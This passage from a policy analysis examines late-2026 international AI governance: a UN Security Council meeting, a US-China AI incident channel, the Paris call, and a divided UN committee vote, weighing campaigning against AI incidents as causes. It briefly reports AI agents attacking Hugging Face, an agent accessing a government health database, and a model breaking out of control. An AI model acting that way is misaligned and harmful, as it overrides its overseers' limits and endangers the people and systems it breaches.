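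The Council took no decision. The French foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, urged states to write common rules under the UN. Russia's representative replied that human control of AI was a matter for each state, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Since France, Russia, China and the United States can each veto a resolution, the Council could hardly have adopted a binding one.

Two days later the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. Their leaders had agreed in May to start government talks (People's Daily, *AI for good*, 2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) called the result a "narrow" deal. Still, if an American model broke into a Chinese hospital's network, a quick call might persuade Beijing that this was an accident and not an attack. But that call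 would come after something had gone wrong, whereas a red line is meant to keep people from building the dangerous system.

Governments that had stayed out of the September statement joined the Paris call of 9 November, whose commitments were more limited. Britain and Japan took part, along with seven companies. Developers promised to disclose known risks, build in ways of interrupting their models, and include misuse and loss of control in their evaluations. Non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. Libnanews (2026) reported that the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

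Finland supported both texts, so governments do not have to choose between them. The September leaders asked for compulsory rules, but the countries that host most frontier developers did not join them. The Paris organisers got developers to sign a voluntary text. Its public directory is the most promising part because outsiders could see which companies had tested for loss of control, though companies will have an incentive to call their worst results sensitive.

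### A vote on who runs the talks

The last outcome before December came from the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions. The committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. Russia's UN mission dated the vote to 24 November, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) dated it to 25 November.

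Sources also disagree about the number of abstentions, though the difference doesn't affect the result. Russian outlets, including Kommersant, reported 42. EconoTimes, citing a UN press release, reported 47, but it gave the same number for a separate vote on trade, so it may have mixed up the two votes.

The draft contains no red lines. In its 13 points, Russia and its co-sponsors (Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea) affirmed the UN's role in discussing AI, excluded military uses, and said that states should respect human rights throughout an AI system's life. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the text also warned against a few companies and countries monopolising AI. The Russian state outlet Sputnik presented the vote as a defeat for the West in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026).

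Supporters included China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Qatar, according to the Russian site Nakanune. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft was an attempt to influence another UN process before the real discussions had begun, and Canada called its own objections mainly procedural. Mexico voted in favour but wanted states to respect the mandates they had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no guaranteed money to attend the next dialogue.

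The 79 votes for and 57 against are a poor guide to which states support limits on AI. Norway and Canada had asked for binding safety rules in September but voted no in November. Russia wrote the draft, although it had spent the previous week obstructing rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva. For now, the states that most want the UN in charge are largely different from those that most want strict rules for developers, and a campaign for red lines would need both groups.

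The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. The same states vote there, so adoption was likely, but the draft would only recommend how to continue talks.

### What did civil society cause?

The organisers' best evidence is about access, such as Yoshua Bengio's presentation of the Global Call to the UN Security Council in September 2025. He appeared before the Council again a year later as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel.

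But his requests had changed by then. According to Xinhua, he asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. In that account he didn't ask for red lines. He may have thought it improper for a co-chair of a scientific panel to campaign, or thought incident reporting would be easier to obtain.

The US-China incident channel was announced two days after Bengio spoke, and he had asked for almost the same thing. His speech can't have caused the deal, because the two leaders had agreed to start talks in May and their officials had already met when Roytburg published on 24 September. Years of similar advice from scientists may still have made the idea familiar.

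The campaign's own claims about government support also need careful reading. *AI red lines: a research agenda* cites a brief analysis of one Security Council session, which found that nearly all members "support regulating AI or establishing red lines". That description covers both governments that want voluntary testing and governments that want a ban. The agenda also asks which country could be the campaign's "champion", as Britain had been for AI safety institutes. No government appears to have taken on that role for a list of red lines by December 2026.

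Türk's speech is the closest match in wording, and a government adviser who heard "red lines" in September 2026 might well have thought of the Global Call. But Türk's office could have made the same request without the campaign. European rights groups were using the term for AI by early 2021, and later that year his predecessor, Michelle Bachelet, asked states to ban AI applications that cannot comply with human-rights law.

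The published accounts of the eight outcomes include no government draft that borrowed the campaign's language and no official who named the Global Call as the reason for a decision. Either would be stronger evidence of influence. Civil society probably had a real but diffuse effect on the outcomes by giving officials vocabulary, speakers and some public attention, but this did not produce a prohibition.

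### The summer's incidents as a rival explanation

The actions of AI systems may have done more than campaigning to get governments' attention. In the ten months after the Global Call's launch, states adopted nothing close to what it asked for. But within eleven weeks of the July attack on Hugging Face, Türk had asked for red lines, more than 20 leaders had called for binding rules, the Security Council had held its first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI, and the United States and China had their incident channel.

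Officials themselves referred to such events. The Center on International Cooperation noted that the UN's scientific panel published an account of the Hugging Face attack as the Assembly opened. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database. In the Chinese framework, TC260 described a similar break-out.

The content of the agreements also fits this explanation. Governments reacting to accidents would want to hear about them quickly, test models more carefully and be able to interrupt them, which is roughly what the autumn's texts cover. Governments responding mainly to the Global Call would be expected to ban at least an easy case, such as AI control of nuclear weapons, but the texts contain no bans.

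Timing alone is weak evidence, though, because world leaders come to the UN every September regardless of AI incidents. In the Assembly's 2026 general debate, 128 of 194 speakers raised AI, up from five in 2022. The July attack can't explain all of that growth.

Trump and Xi discussed guardrails in May, two months before the attack, so the attack can't have prompted those talks. Tech Times traced their interest to Anthropic's Mythos model, which had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser in April. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for their September meeting. Scientists and campaigners had spread such fears for years, but a model that could break into banks and power grids gave both presidents a more immediate reason to worry.

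The two explanations are hard to separate completely. Well before July, Bengio and others had warned about systems that evade human control, so when it happened, officials already had experts to call and a name for the problem. Governments probably acted in the autumn of 2026 because of the incidents, though campaigners may have partly influenced how they talked about it.

Neither changed the American position. Kratsios addressed the Security Council ten weeks after an American company's agents had attacked another company, and he repeated the objection to global governance that his government had made the year before.
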